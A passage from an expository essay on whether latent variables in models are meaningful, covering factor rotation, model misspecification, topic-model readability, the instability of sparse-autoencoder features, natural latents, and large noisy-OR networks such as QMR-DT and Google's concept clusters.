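So a prior fixes what a variable stands for only where it breaks a symmetry of the likelihood. The Laplace prior still doesn't determine which factor comes first or which end of it counts as high, and it doesn't identify either factor as verbal ability. It also assumes that students' abilities follow a Laplace distribution, which may be false. If real abilities are Gaussian, no direction is special, and any axes found with the Laplace model come from that assumption or from chance.

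*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that investigators name their factors and then treat them as real things. He considered "verbal ability" shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. He still thought latent variables were useful to a scientist who already has a theory about a construct and is willing to assume that the variable measures it.

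### When the model is wrong

A variable can also be misleading when the data pick out a single best value for it. Steinhardt (2017), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification. For example, if someone fits a straight line to the curve y = x², the best slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 3 between x = 1 and x = 2. Both estimates can be made as precise as anyone likes, but neither is the slope of the curve, which changes from point to point.

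Latent variables make this error harder to notice, because it seems obvious that they have a true value. Economists, for instance, model a shopper's choice of drink with a latent utility, a number for how much she values each drink. Steinhardt supposes that shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days and that the data omit temperature. To put numbers on his example, suppose every shopper chooses a cold drink 80% of the time on warm days and 20% on cool days. In a standard choice model, the cold drink's advantage in utility is the logarithm of the odds of choosing it, or +1.39 on warm days and −1.39 on cool ones. If half the days are warm, shoppers choose cold drinks half the time, so a model without temperature puts the advantage at zero and describes every shopper as indifferent, although nobody is indifferent on any day. If nine days in ten are warm, the model puts the advantage at 1.05, as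 if the same shoppers had a settled preference for cold drinks.

The model may also conclude that cardholders like cold drinks if people with loyalty cards happen to shop on warm days. In each case, the variable called "utility" has taken whatever values improved the fit. Steinhardt calls it a notational sleight of hand to believe that the variable must still represent utility, and adds that the shoppers' preferences may not even have the form of a utility function. Economists who design timber auctions face the same problem with higher stakes, because they need the bidders' real valuations to predict bids under different rules.

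He proposes judging a latent variable by whether it gives good predictions in many conditions, including ones that an intervention would create. The drinks model would fail this test as soon as the weather changed. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes most of those conditions.

One commenter on the essay replies that a capable learner wouldn't stay stuck with a straight line, and would try other models until one fitted. Another wonders whether a well-specified model of a person would have to include every neuron in her brain. The first commenter seems right about curves. But while a more flexible model is less likely to be misspecified, it also has more ways to fit the same data equally well with different latent variables.

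A small amount of outside evidence can help. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) studied models that infer the missing labels of data points from several unreliable sources. The latent variable in these models is supposed to be the correct label. They proved that when the model is misspecified, estimates from unlabelled data alone have an extra bias, and they derived a correction that provably removes this bias in some cases.

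### Topics that predict well and topics that people can read

Topic models are the best-known large latent-variable models whose variables aren't named in advance. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of several topics. Researchers name a topic by reading its most probable words.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) tested whether people could see what a topic's words had in common. People saw six words in random order and had to pick out the intruder. Five were among the topic's most probable words, and the intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another. With "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost anyone will pick "apple". If people can't recognise a theme, they have to guess, and will be right one time in six. In a second task, people saw the title and opening of an article with four topics, and had to find the topic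 to which the model gave a low probability for that article.

Chang and colleagues had online workers do these tasks for three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. They compared the answers with held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it hasn't seen, which was the usual measure of quality. The correlated topic model generally had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics did worst with the human judges.

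So the models that predicted better did not have more readable variables, and sometimes had less readable ones, even though all three models have priors or explicit probabilities and a clear account of how documents arise. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because spotting the intruder shows only that a topic's top words belong together, not that the topic is active in the documents a reader would file under its name.

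### Priors taken from earlier research

The strongest evidence for priors comes from biology, where researchers can take them from decades of earlier work. *Encoding Domain Information with Sparse Priors for Inferring Explainable Latent Variables* (Qoku and Buettner, 2021) presents spex-LVM, a factor model of gene activity in single cells. Public databases list the genes that take part in each known biological process, and the model assigns one factor to each list.

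Each loading has a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation can vary up to a limit set by the lists. The limit is about 1 for genes on the factor's list and less than 0.1 for all others. A loading far outside its expected range is improbable but possible, so strong evidence can override the list.

This prior breaks the rotation symmetry even though the factors are Gaussian. If a gene belongs only to the first of two lists and has a loading of 1 on the first factor, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give it a loading of 0.71 on the second factor, more than seven prior standard deviations from zero. The likelihood is the same for both sets of axes, but the prior favors the axes that match the factors' names because the lists came from earlier experiments.

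Qoku and Buettner tested spex-LVM with deliberately corrupted gene lists. They simulated 10,000 cells with 8,000 genes and 100 factors, removed a fraction of the correct genes from each list, and added the same fraction of the incorrect ones. Even 10% corruption can make half of a list wrong. If 800 of the 8,000 genes belong to a factor, it removes 80 of them and adds 720 wrong ones. They also added lists that had nothing to do with the data. During training, the model first matched the lists as given, then dropped the irrelevant factors, and finally corrected many of the wrong entries. The simulated data came from a linear model like the one spex-LVM assumes, so the test provides little evidence about how spex-LVM behaves when its assumptions are wrong.

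Real cells give a better test of the names. In 182 mouse stem cells at known stages of the cell cycle, the factor named for a checkpoint in one phase identified the cells in that phase with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The factor for the whole cell cycle scored 0.76. In 13,576 blood cells from lupus patients, two factors named for interferon, a signalling protein, separated cells treated with interferon from untreated ones.

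The third data set contained about 20,000 cells from the retinas of three donors. The data largely overwrote the gene list for RNA metabolism, so that factor's name no longer described it. The new factor affected a great many genes and tracked which donor a cell came from. Anyone who still used the old name could have mistaken a difference between donors for a difference in metabolism. The factor for turning light into nerve signals changed more helpfully. It gained genes specific to cone cells, and so came to mark the 627 cones in a sample with over 15,000 rods.

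A researcher can see both changes by comparing the original list with the learned loadings. This is an advantage of an explicit prior, because if a factor started without a list, there is nothing to compare its loadings with. But nobody has such lists for the contents of ordinary text.

### Nonlinear models and ignored variables

Factor models assume that the data depend linearly on the latent variables, which is not true of most modern data. A variational autoencoder instead uses a neural network, the decoder, to map the latent variables to a distribution over the data. A second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior over the latent variables. The usual prior is again a standard Gaussian, so the rotation problem remains, and a nonlinear decoder can also undo many other distortions of the latent space.

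Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, reduce this freedom by letting the prior on the latent variables depend on an observed label. They model recordings from animals' brains, where the label might be the direction in which a monkey is reaching. They prove that the latent variables are identifiable if the decoder never maps two latent states to the same firing rates and the prior changes enough from one label to another. With m latent variables and k adjustable statistics for each, the theorem requires mk + 1 suitably different label values.

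In this theorem, "identifiable" means that the latent statistics are determined only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can still mix them, although other assumptions can give stronger results. The theorem also requires enough groups of data with different labels. One of Zhou and Wei's simulations had two latent variables, each with a mean and variance that depended on the label, and used exactly the five groups required. Their model of the monkey data had four latent variables, which would require nine reach directions if both mean and variance depend on direction, but the monkeys reached in only eight. The conditions are hard to check in practice. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that real data may violate their assumptions and that nobody knows the true latent variables in a brain.

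In simulations, the model with labels approximately recovered the true latent variables, while an ordinary variational autoencoder often distorted them. On the monkey data, the models with and without labels fit new recordings almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −123 and −123.4 respectively.

A decoder can also become so good that it stops using its latent variables. Dieng (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling*, writes that latent variables "carry meaning" because they represent the hidden structure of the data, but also that variational autoencoders often suffer from latent variable collapse, in which the learned variables are poor summaries of the data. The training objective shows why this can happen. For each data point x, training tries to maximise

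E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards a decoder that predicts the data well from z, drawn from the encoder's approximate posterior q. The second term penalizes any difference between q and the prior p(z).

Suppose z is one of four equally likely topics. If the encoder assigns a document to one topic with certainty, the objective subtracts 2 bits. But a decoder that predicts each word from the earlier words will soon infer that a document is about football. If conditioning on the topic improves its predictions by only 1.5 bits over the whole document, the objective is half a bit better when the encoder returns the prior for every document and the decoder ignores z. More generally, if the decoder can match the data without z, ignoring z doesn't worsen the objective, whereas using z does whenever the encoder's approximation is imperfect.

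After a collapse, the model still has a variable called "topic" with an explicit prior over its values, and it may predict text very well, but the variable contains no information about any document. Dieng proposes changes to both the models and their training that make the latent variables more useful, so collapse is avoidable. The form of the model doesn't prevent it, though, and someone who read only the prior would not know it had happened.

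### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder is also a learned latent-variable model, and its sparsity penalty acts like a Laplace prior, so it might avoid the rotation problem. Researchers can check by training it twice on the same data with different random starting weights. If the data and the penalty determine the features, both runs should produce the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with several language models. The order of features is arbitrary, so they paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions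 and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

The two runs shared only 30% of their features when the dictionaries had about 131,000 features and were trained for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They shared 42% with dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK.

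The threshold is lenient enough that an equal mixture of two perpendicular features could pass as a match for either. The colleague's "general ability" is one such mixture, and its cosine with both verbal ability and mathematical ability is 0.707.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A good description therefore doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's own units, since another run may divide the same activations into different features that also have good descriptions.

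In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated what the unstable features are by training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and recording how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model was older and smaller, and the test compared only the decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

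The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Removing them did little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable ones still did far more harm to the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of the next token.

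They also found the rotation problem. Individual unstable features didn't recur from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) every time. The axes within that subspace seem to differ between runs, so the sparsity penalty evidently doesn't break the symmetry there.

Training on more data makes learned features more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test against the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference almost from the start. Automatic scores for the features' descriptions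 showed no steady trend, and dictionaries trained on less data sometimes scored higher. As with topic models, neither a good fit nor a convincing description guaranteed that another run would find the same variables.

### Are the features basic units?

Learned features vary with the size of the dictionary as well as with the seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could be unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others only repeated what it already contained, in finer detail or in new combinations.

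Researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary to see whether the features divide further. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This suggests that large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features as well as basic ones.

The sparsity penalty itself can produce such compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions with a strength of 1 each, their L1 penalty is 2. A single "blue square" direction rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is only 1.41. Here the prior breaks the symmetry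 but favours the wrong features, the compounds.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best reply so far. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features, that no combination of up to 2K feature directions comes close to cancelling out, and that every set of K features occurs somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. It proves that the dictionary of features is then unique, apart from order, among all dictionaries of comparable efficiency. A smaller dictionary that still described every activation exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

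The last assumption rules out "blue square". One fixed direction can't rebuild every input if some are strongly blue and only faintly square. The nine-feature dictionary does work when colour and shape are always either fully present or absent. Whether a network has unique features may therefore depend on whether the features' strengths vary independently in that network and its data.

Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that such features exist, but they use it to predict that dictionaries of any size should find the most common features first and keep them as they grow. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of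 text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap never exceeded 15%.

They also examined cases in which a broad feature breaks up as the dictionary grows. A feature for words that begin with "a" became worse at detecting them in medium-sized dictionaries, where features for "ab" and "ap" detected some of those words instead. It recovered in the largest dictionaries. The decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest. Some of the apparent compounds in earlier work may therefore come from penalties that were too strict.

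These results contradict the ones on seeds less than the headline figures suggest. In both, common features tend to recur and rare ones don't. Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small dictionary, which are mostly common, in larger dictionaries, which offer more possible matches. They also studied embedding models, and text-generating models may behave differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that uniqueness requires conditions such as directions that aren't too similar, and that it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet them. It adds that the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems describe. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it eventually agree, but only by assuming identifiability.

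### When one model's variables translate into another's

Two models may not need identical variables. It might be enough if someone who understood one model could work out its variables from the other's. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes two Bayesian agents who study the same spreadsheet independently and end up with the same predictions but possibly different latent variables. It examines when a latent variable in one agent's model must be a function of the other's.

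*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, answers Wentworth's own argument about names, which opened the case against probabilistic models. In the exact case with two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions.

1. Given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything that they have in common.
2. Anyone can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

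Suppose one agent has a natural latent variable, and a second agent has latent variables that also make X₁ and X₂ independent. Given the second agent's variables, anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. The natural latent variable can be computed from either X₁ or X₂, so it is independent of itself given the second agent's variables. This is possible only if those variables fix its value, so it is a function of them.

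Suppose the school tests are long enough to measure ability with almost no error. Verbal ability is then very nearly natural for reading and vocabulary, because either score is enough to estimate it accurately and it explains their correlation. The colleague who prefers general ability and a leaning towards words can calculate verbal ability as 0.71 times general ability plus 0.71 times the leaning. General ability isn't natural for these two tests, since neither score gives any information about the mathematical part of it. So the conditions favour verbal ability, which the Gaussian prior did not, but only because someone chose to compare reading with vocabulary. For all four tests, any three scores are enough to estimate both factors as a pair, and this is true however the pair is rotated.

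Real models meet the conditions only partly. According to Wentworth and Lorell, many distributions have no natural latent variable, even an approximate one, and the interesting cases are usually approximate. An exact one exists only if the observed variables are independent given some quantity that can be computed exactly from any one of them. Noise normally prevents this. For example, a single toss gives almost no evidence about whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, but a batch of 1,000 tosses reveals it almost perfectly. The coin's bias is therefore close to a natural latent variable when the observed variables are two such batches, but far from one when they are single tosses.

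The agents must also make the same predictions and agree on what counts as an observation. Two dictionaries trained on the same network come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but the studies of seeds tested a stricter one, that each feature in one dictionary has a match in the other. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found may well translate as a group, because they occupy nearly the same subspace in every run. Even so, a person who had named each of them in one dictionary would have to name them again in the next.

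## What happened when probabilistic models grew to millions of variables

The builders of the first large Bayesian networks knew what each variable meant because medical experts had chosen them all. *Variational Training for Large-Scale Noisy-OR Bayesian Networks* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, QMR-DT, which dates from 1991 and links about 600 major diseases to about 4,000 possible symptoms and other findings. Even so, the network was too large for anyone to calculate its exact answers.

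### Six hundred diseases

QMR-DT has two layers, and every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. If 50 diseases can cause a fever, an ordinary probability table for fever needs 2⁵⁰ rows, or about a quadrillion. QMR-DT instead uses noisy-OR, a rule that gives each disease the patient has its own independent chance of causing the fever:

P(no fever) = (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

The product has one factor for each disease the patient has, and p₁ is the probability that the first of these would cause a fever by itself. The leak probability, p₀, covers every cause outside the model. The model now needs only 51 numbers for fever. A doctor can dispute any of them separately, so QMR-DT is decomposable in Lipton's terms.

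The difficulty comes from the findings a patient has. The probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease, so an absent finding changes the odds of each disease separately. The probability that a finding is present is one minus that product, so evidence for one possible cause lowers the probability of the others.

Let A and B be the probabilities that two findings are absent, given some set of diseases. The probability that both are present is

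(1 − A)(1 − B) = 1 − A − B + AB

A computer can quickly sum each of these four terms over all possible sets of diseases, because each term is a product over diseases. But each additional finding doubles the number of terms, so twenty findings give about a million terms and forty give about a trillion. Platt, Kıcıman and Maltz note in *Fast Variational Inference for Large-scale Internet Diagnosis* that exact inference in such a network takes time that grows exponentially with the number of positive symptoms.

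### Why no method is always fast

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem for Bayesian networks in general. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in them is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody has found any.

The reason is that a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle with many true-or-false unknowns and a list of conditions they must meet. Each unknown is represented by a coin toss, and each condition by a node that is true when the condition holds. A final node is true only if all the conditions hold. This node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always compute that probability quickly could also quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

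Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing an approximation with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard too. Suppose an algorithm could estimate any posterior probability with an error below 0.5. It could then estimate the probability that the first unknown is true, given that the final node is true. If that unknown is true in every solution, its posterior is 1, so the estimate must be above 0.5. If it is false in every solution, the estimate must be below 0.5. If it is true in some solutions and false in others, either value can lead to a solution. Setting the first unknown according to the estimate, then repeating this for each remaining unknown with the earlier ones fixed, would therefore find a solution if the puzzle has one.

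These results concern the worst cases. An approximation can work well on a particular medical network, but someone has to test it there, because no fast method has a useful guarantee for all such networks.

QMR-DT's developers estimated the posterior by random simulation, and later researchers calculated upper and lower bounds on it instead. A doctor who asks why the program rates pneumonia as likely can still read the number that links pneumonia to fever. But the program's answer also depends on the approximation, which such numbers don't describe.

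### Nearly 19,000 faults with known names

Platt and colleagues used the same kind of network to find out why requests to a large web service fail. Their model has 18,848 possible faults, more than 30 times the number of diseases in QMR-DT. Each fault belongs to something with a name, such as a web server, a type of browser, or one of the separately run networks that make up the Internet. The log entry for each request lists which of these the request involved, and this determines which arrows to draw. An expert sets the arrows' strengths.

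The team needed several approximations to make the calculation fast enough. The most important one treats the faults as independent even after the failures are known, although explaining away makes competing causes depend on each other. Nobody could calculate the true posterior for comparison, so the team generated artificial data from 2,000 faults with known failure rates. A very fast version that read the data once had a typical error of 0.034 in the estimated rates, and reading the data 20 times reduced the error to 0.0075. The artificial requests followed the model's own rules, so the test measures the quality of the approximation but doesn't show whether real requests fail in this way.

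Platt and colleagues examined real logs from a two-and-a-half-hour period with unusually many failures. Only two faults had an estimated rate above 0.1. Both belonged to networks in the same city and occurred at about the same time. Platt and colleagues suggest that the networks shared a faulty router, or that someone in that city had launched an attack.

Neither explanation is a variable in the model, which assumes that faults arise independently. People understood the output well enough to notice a cause missing from the model. A model with thousands of variables can evidently stay readable if each variable belongs to something people can identify and inspect.

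### A million concepts that nobody chose

Google had a program learn the ideas behind what people write, because no ready-made list of them exists. *Method and apparatus for characterizing documents based on clusters of related words*, a patent by Harik and Shazeer that goes back to a 2002 application, describes a Bayesian network that ignores word order and has two kinds of node. Word nodes stand for words and fixed phrases such as "palo alto". Cluster nodes are latent variables, intended to represent the ideas a person has in mind before writing. A weighted link from a cluster to a word gives the probability that the cluster, when active, produces the word. Clusters can activate other clusters in the same way. One extra node is always active and accounts for words that no cluster explains.

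Several active clusters combine by noisy-OR. In the patent's example, three active clusters link to a fourth with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The fourth stays off only if all three links fail:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

It therefore switches on with probability 1 − 0.504 = 0.496. This is less than 0.6, the sum of the weights, because more than one link can succeed at once.

This rule lets the model use context. In another of the patent's examples, a cluster produces "elephant" with probability 0.5 and "grey" with probability 0.4. Suppose that a second cluster produces "skies" and "grey" with the same probabilities, that each cluster is active in 1% of texts, and that these words have no other source. If a text is known only to contain "grey", each cluster has a 0.50 probability of being active. If the text is then found to contain "elephant" too, the first cluster is certain to be active,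 and the probability of the second falls to 0.016. This is another case of explaining away, which, according to *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023), lets inference in these networks pick the smallest set of causes that fits the evidence.

### How the program adds a concept

The program learns mainly from search sessions, each containing all the words one person typed into a search engine in one day. Harik and Shazeer and the companion patent application, *Method and apparatus for learning a probabilistic generative model for text*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows.

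1. The program starts with the node that is always active and links it directly to the words.
2. It reads a batch of sessions and estimates which clusters were active in each.
3. If a session contains enough words, the program can create a new cluster linked to those words.
4. If an existing cluster was probably active in a session that contains an unfamiliar word, the program considers a link from the cluster to that word.
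5. It adjusts the weights to fit the sessions and deletes links that probably don't exist or add too little.
6. It repeats the process, with twice as many sessions each time until it uses all of them.

No one has to name or approve a concept for the model to learn it. A new cluster often begins as a mixture of unrelated words, since one person may search for a film and a fast car on the same day. It becomes more coherent only if other sessions strengthen some of its links and weaken the rest. The cluster disappears if its initial links are too weak, but if they are too strong, it takes words from good clusters before it represents a concept. The engineers therefore chose strengths at which they expected each new cluster to be active about 100 times in the next round.

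Harik and Shazeer's patent reports about 1.3 million clusters. It also mentions 5 million concepts, but only as an assumption for estimating how much computation the model would need. Google later used a system called Rephil, which seems to be a successor to this model. A Meetup announcement for a talk about Rephil describes "a giant Bayesian network with concepts as nodes" and notes that nobody specifies the concepts in advance. Rephil's size is unconfirmed. Murphy's textbook *Machine learning* (2012) briefly sketches a deep noisy-OR network that Google uses for text, but Ji and colleagues remark that the sketch includes few technical details.

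### What the engineers could read

The engineers could look at any cluster's strongest words, and the software could name the cluster by joining a few of them. Harik and Shazeer call these names "largely a mnemonic device". The software adds the names after training, and they don't affect the calculation, as in Wentworth's argument. Four of the patent's examples show how much the clusters differ.

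| Prominent words | What the cluster seems to represent |
|---|---|
| jobs, job, employment, in, job-search, careers | Looking for work |
| john, david, mark, paul, michael, scott | First names |
| pictures, of, picture, photos, pics, images | Ways of asking for a picture |
| palo-alto, menlo-park, restaurant, evvia, palo, straits-cafe | Restaurants around Palo Alto |

These clusters are quite easy to recognise, and Harik and Shazeer confirm that Evvia and Straits Cafe are restaurants in Palo Alto. Some of the links between clusters also make sense. For example, the cluster for jobs links to clusters for education, salaries and jobs in India. A reader can learn much more from such a page than from the weights of one neuron.

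However, most of these examples come from the largest clusters, and the Palo Alto cluster appeared because someone had searched for restaurants there. A fair test would have been to draw clusters at random and ask people to interpret them, perhaps with the word-intrusion test used on topic models. Reading all 1.3 million clusters at one minute each would take about 21,700 hours, or roughly eleven working years, which a large company could pay for. The links are a bigger problem. Each node can have about 100 parents, so there could be up to 130 million links into the clusters alone.

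Some tasks require understanding only a small part of the model. Harik and Shazeer suggest that engineers could use a few pornographic words to find the pornographic clusters, then use those clusters to make search safe for children. They would not need to understand the clusters for jobs or restaurants, but they would still need to check that the pornographic clusters became active on the right pages.

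### Lyrics, arrows and rumours

A cluster can have a recognisable list of words and still be active in the wrong documents. Harik and Shazeer found this when they trained the model on searches and applied it to web pages. Web pages contain many more verbs than searches do, and many of the verbs in searches come from people looking for song lyrics. The model therefore often classified most web pages as partly about song lyrics. The engineers corrected this by making the node that is always active produce words at the rates found in web pages, so that the model could account for ordinary verbs without using a cluster. Someone who read only the words in the lyrics cluster would probably have named it sensibly and missed the error.

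The direction of an arrow can also mislead. In QMR-DT, an arrow from flu to fever represents a claim about cause and effect. Google's program numbers its clusters and allows links only from lower numbers to higher ones. Every few rounds it renumbers them so that common clusters come first, which reverses some arrows. The program rescales the weights of those arrows so that the expected number of times the linked clusters appear together stays the same.

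For example, suppose cluster A is active in 1,000 sessions and activates cluster B with probability 0.5, while B is active in 10,000 sessions. The link accounts for about 500 sessions in which both are active. If the program reverses the arrow, the new weight is 500/10,000, or 0.05. The arrow's direction now shows which cluster is more common and is no evidence of which idea leads to the other.

Exact inference was infeasible in a network of this size, so the engineers used an approximation called loopy belief propagation. Each node sends its neighbours a message about how probable they are, and the nodes revise their own probabilities as messages arrive. This gives exact answers if no two nodes are connected by more than one route. Otherwise, the same evidence can return to a node and be counted again.

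Harik and Shazeer compare the problem to a rumour. Person A tells B that the stock market will rise, B tells C, and C tells A that someone else expects it to rise. A becomes more confident, although nobody has added evidence. The method usually settles on a good answer, but sometimes settles on a wrong one or never settles. An engineer who finds a suspicious probability therefore has to consider the clusters, the weights and the route the messages took.

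It is also unclear whether another training run would have produced the same concepts. *Discovering Hidden Variables in Noisy-Or Networks using Quartet Tests* presents an algorithm that provably recovers the hidden causes in some two-layer noisy-OR networks. The algorithm requires every hidden cause to have four observed effects that share no other parent. Diseases with distinctive symptoms might meet this condition, but it is hard to meet with ordinary words, which often belong to many subjects. Google's network also has more than two layers.

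### A smaller network for each document

One document usually involves very few of a model's concepts, so a program can ignore most of the network. Google's program first selects the clusters that could plausibly have produced the words in the text. For the text "office", it considered 12 clusters out of more than a million. For "palo alto restaurants", it used a network of 8 nodes and 16 links.

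Ji and colleagues developed a more systematic version of this idea for training noisy-OR networks. Their method builds a local model for each document.

1. It selects the words that occur in the document.
2. It adds every topic from which a chain of arrows leads to one of those words.
3. It sets all other topics to zero and calculates probabilities only for the topics it has kept.
4. It still takes into account the absent words that the remaining topics could have produced, because their absence is evidence against those topics.

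The method relies on a topic usually being improbable if none of the words below it occurs. On a small collection with 44 topics, where the full calculation was possible, the average log-likelihood of new documents was −14.50 with the full network and −14.51 with local models (higher is better). With an inference method based on random sampling, training on local models reduced the log-likelihood from −14.18 to −17.11. Whether the pruning does harm therefore depends on the inference method, and nobody could tell from the pruned graph alone.

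Local models made much larger networks practical.

| Data | Documents for training | Topics | Words and phrases | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 430,213 | 49,543 | 199,861 | 1,268,551 |
| Restaurant reviews | 483,448 | 125,798 | 117,702 | 960,419 |

On 50 processors, one round of inference over all the papers took about 26 minutes with the full network and 17 seconds with local models. For the reviews, the time fell from about 35 minutes to 47 seconds.

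A local model can also serve as an explanation. For example, the word "program" activates a space topic when it appears with "NASA" and "orbit", and a computing topic when it appears with "software" and "ftp". A reader can follow this without seeing the other topics. But a local model, like an attribution graph, covers only one input.

Ji and colleagues call probabilistic graphical models interpretable, but their experiments measured how well the large networks fitted new documents and how fast the networks trained. They did not ask people to read the 125,798 restaurant topics. A separate clustering program, rather than Bayesian inference, produced the topics by grouping words that occur together and then grouping the groups. Training only adjusted the weights of the resulting links. The experiments show that people can train noisy-OR networks with over 100,000 latent variables, but leave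 open how many of those variables anyone could name.

### Many copies of one variable

Harik and Shazeer's estimate of what training requires shows why a raw count of variables can be misleading. They imagine 5 million concepts, 1 million words and 5 billion search sessions. Since any concept could be active in any session, each session needs its own copy of the network, which gives 30 quadrillion nodes. But the "jobs" node stands for the same thing in every session, as does every other node, so someone trying to understand the model has 6 million kinds of node to learn, however many sessions there are.

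Some large models have only one important kind. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, present a rating system for online games that generalises the Elo system used in chess. Every player has a latent skill, so a service with a million players has a million latent variables. In each match, a player's performance is her skill plus random noise, and the better performance wins. If the noise has a standard deviation of β for everyone, then, ignoring draws,

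P(Ann beats Ben) = Φ((Ann's skill − Ben's skill) / (β√2))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. A player whose skill is β higher than her opponent's wins 76% of the time. This meaning comes from the model's design and applies to every pair of players. It is also easy to test, because the service can check whether players with that lead really do win about 76% of their matches.

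TrueSkill can also infer individual skills from team results, because it tracks how uncertain each estimate is. If a team's performance is the sum of its players' performances, a surprising win raises each player's skill estimate in proportion to that estimate's variance. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer are teammates, and the standard deviations of their estimates are 2 and 8. The variances are 4 and 64, so the newcomer's estimate rises 16 times as much. Someone who knows this rule can explain any player's change in rating.

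The name "skill" can still be partly wrong. *Heteroscedastic TrueSkill* (2026), whose abstract appears in Ralf Herbrich's *Publications*, points out that the standard model can't separate skill from consistency. Suppose a player's skill is β above her opponents', but her performance is three times as variable as theirs. She would win only 62% of her matches. A model that assumes the same noise for everyone would estimate her skill lead at 0.45β, less than half its true size. The newer model adds a variable for each player's consistency, which doubles the number of player variables but gives a reader only one more kind to learn.

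### Twenty numbers for every Xbox user

The same reasoning doesn't show that a recommendation model is easy to understand if nothing fixes what each kind of variable means. *One-class Collaborative Filtering with Random Graphs* (Paquet and Koenigstein, 2013) describes a Bayesian model that recommended films on Xbox, and tests it on a sample of 6.2 million users and about 12,000 films. Each user and each film has a vector of 20 latent numbers. The better a user's vector matches a film's, the more likely the user is to enjoy that film.

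The users' vectors contain 124 million numbers along only 20 axes. Nobody can say what any one axis means, because the Gaussian prior leaves the axes free to rotate, as in the model of school tests. The approximation used for inference treats each user's 20 numbers as independent, which may favour some axes over others but wouldn't give them a meaning. A reader can still compare whole vectors, for example to find films that appeal to similar users.

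Paquet and Koenigstein call their model "simple to interpret", and one part of it deserves the description. They separate two reasons for watching a film:

P(watch) = P(consider the film) × P(like it, once considered)

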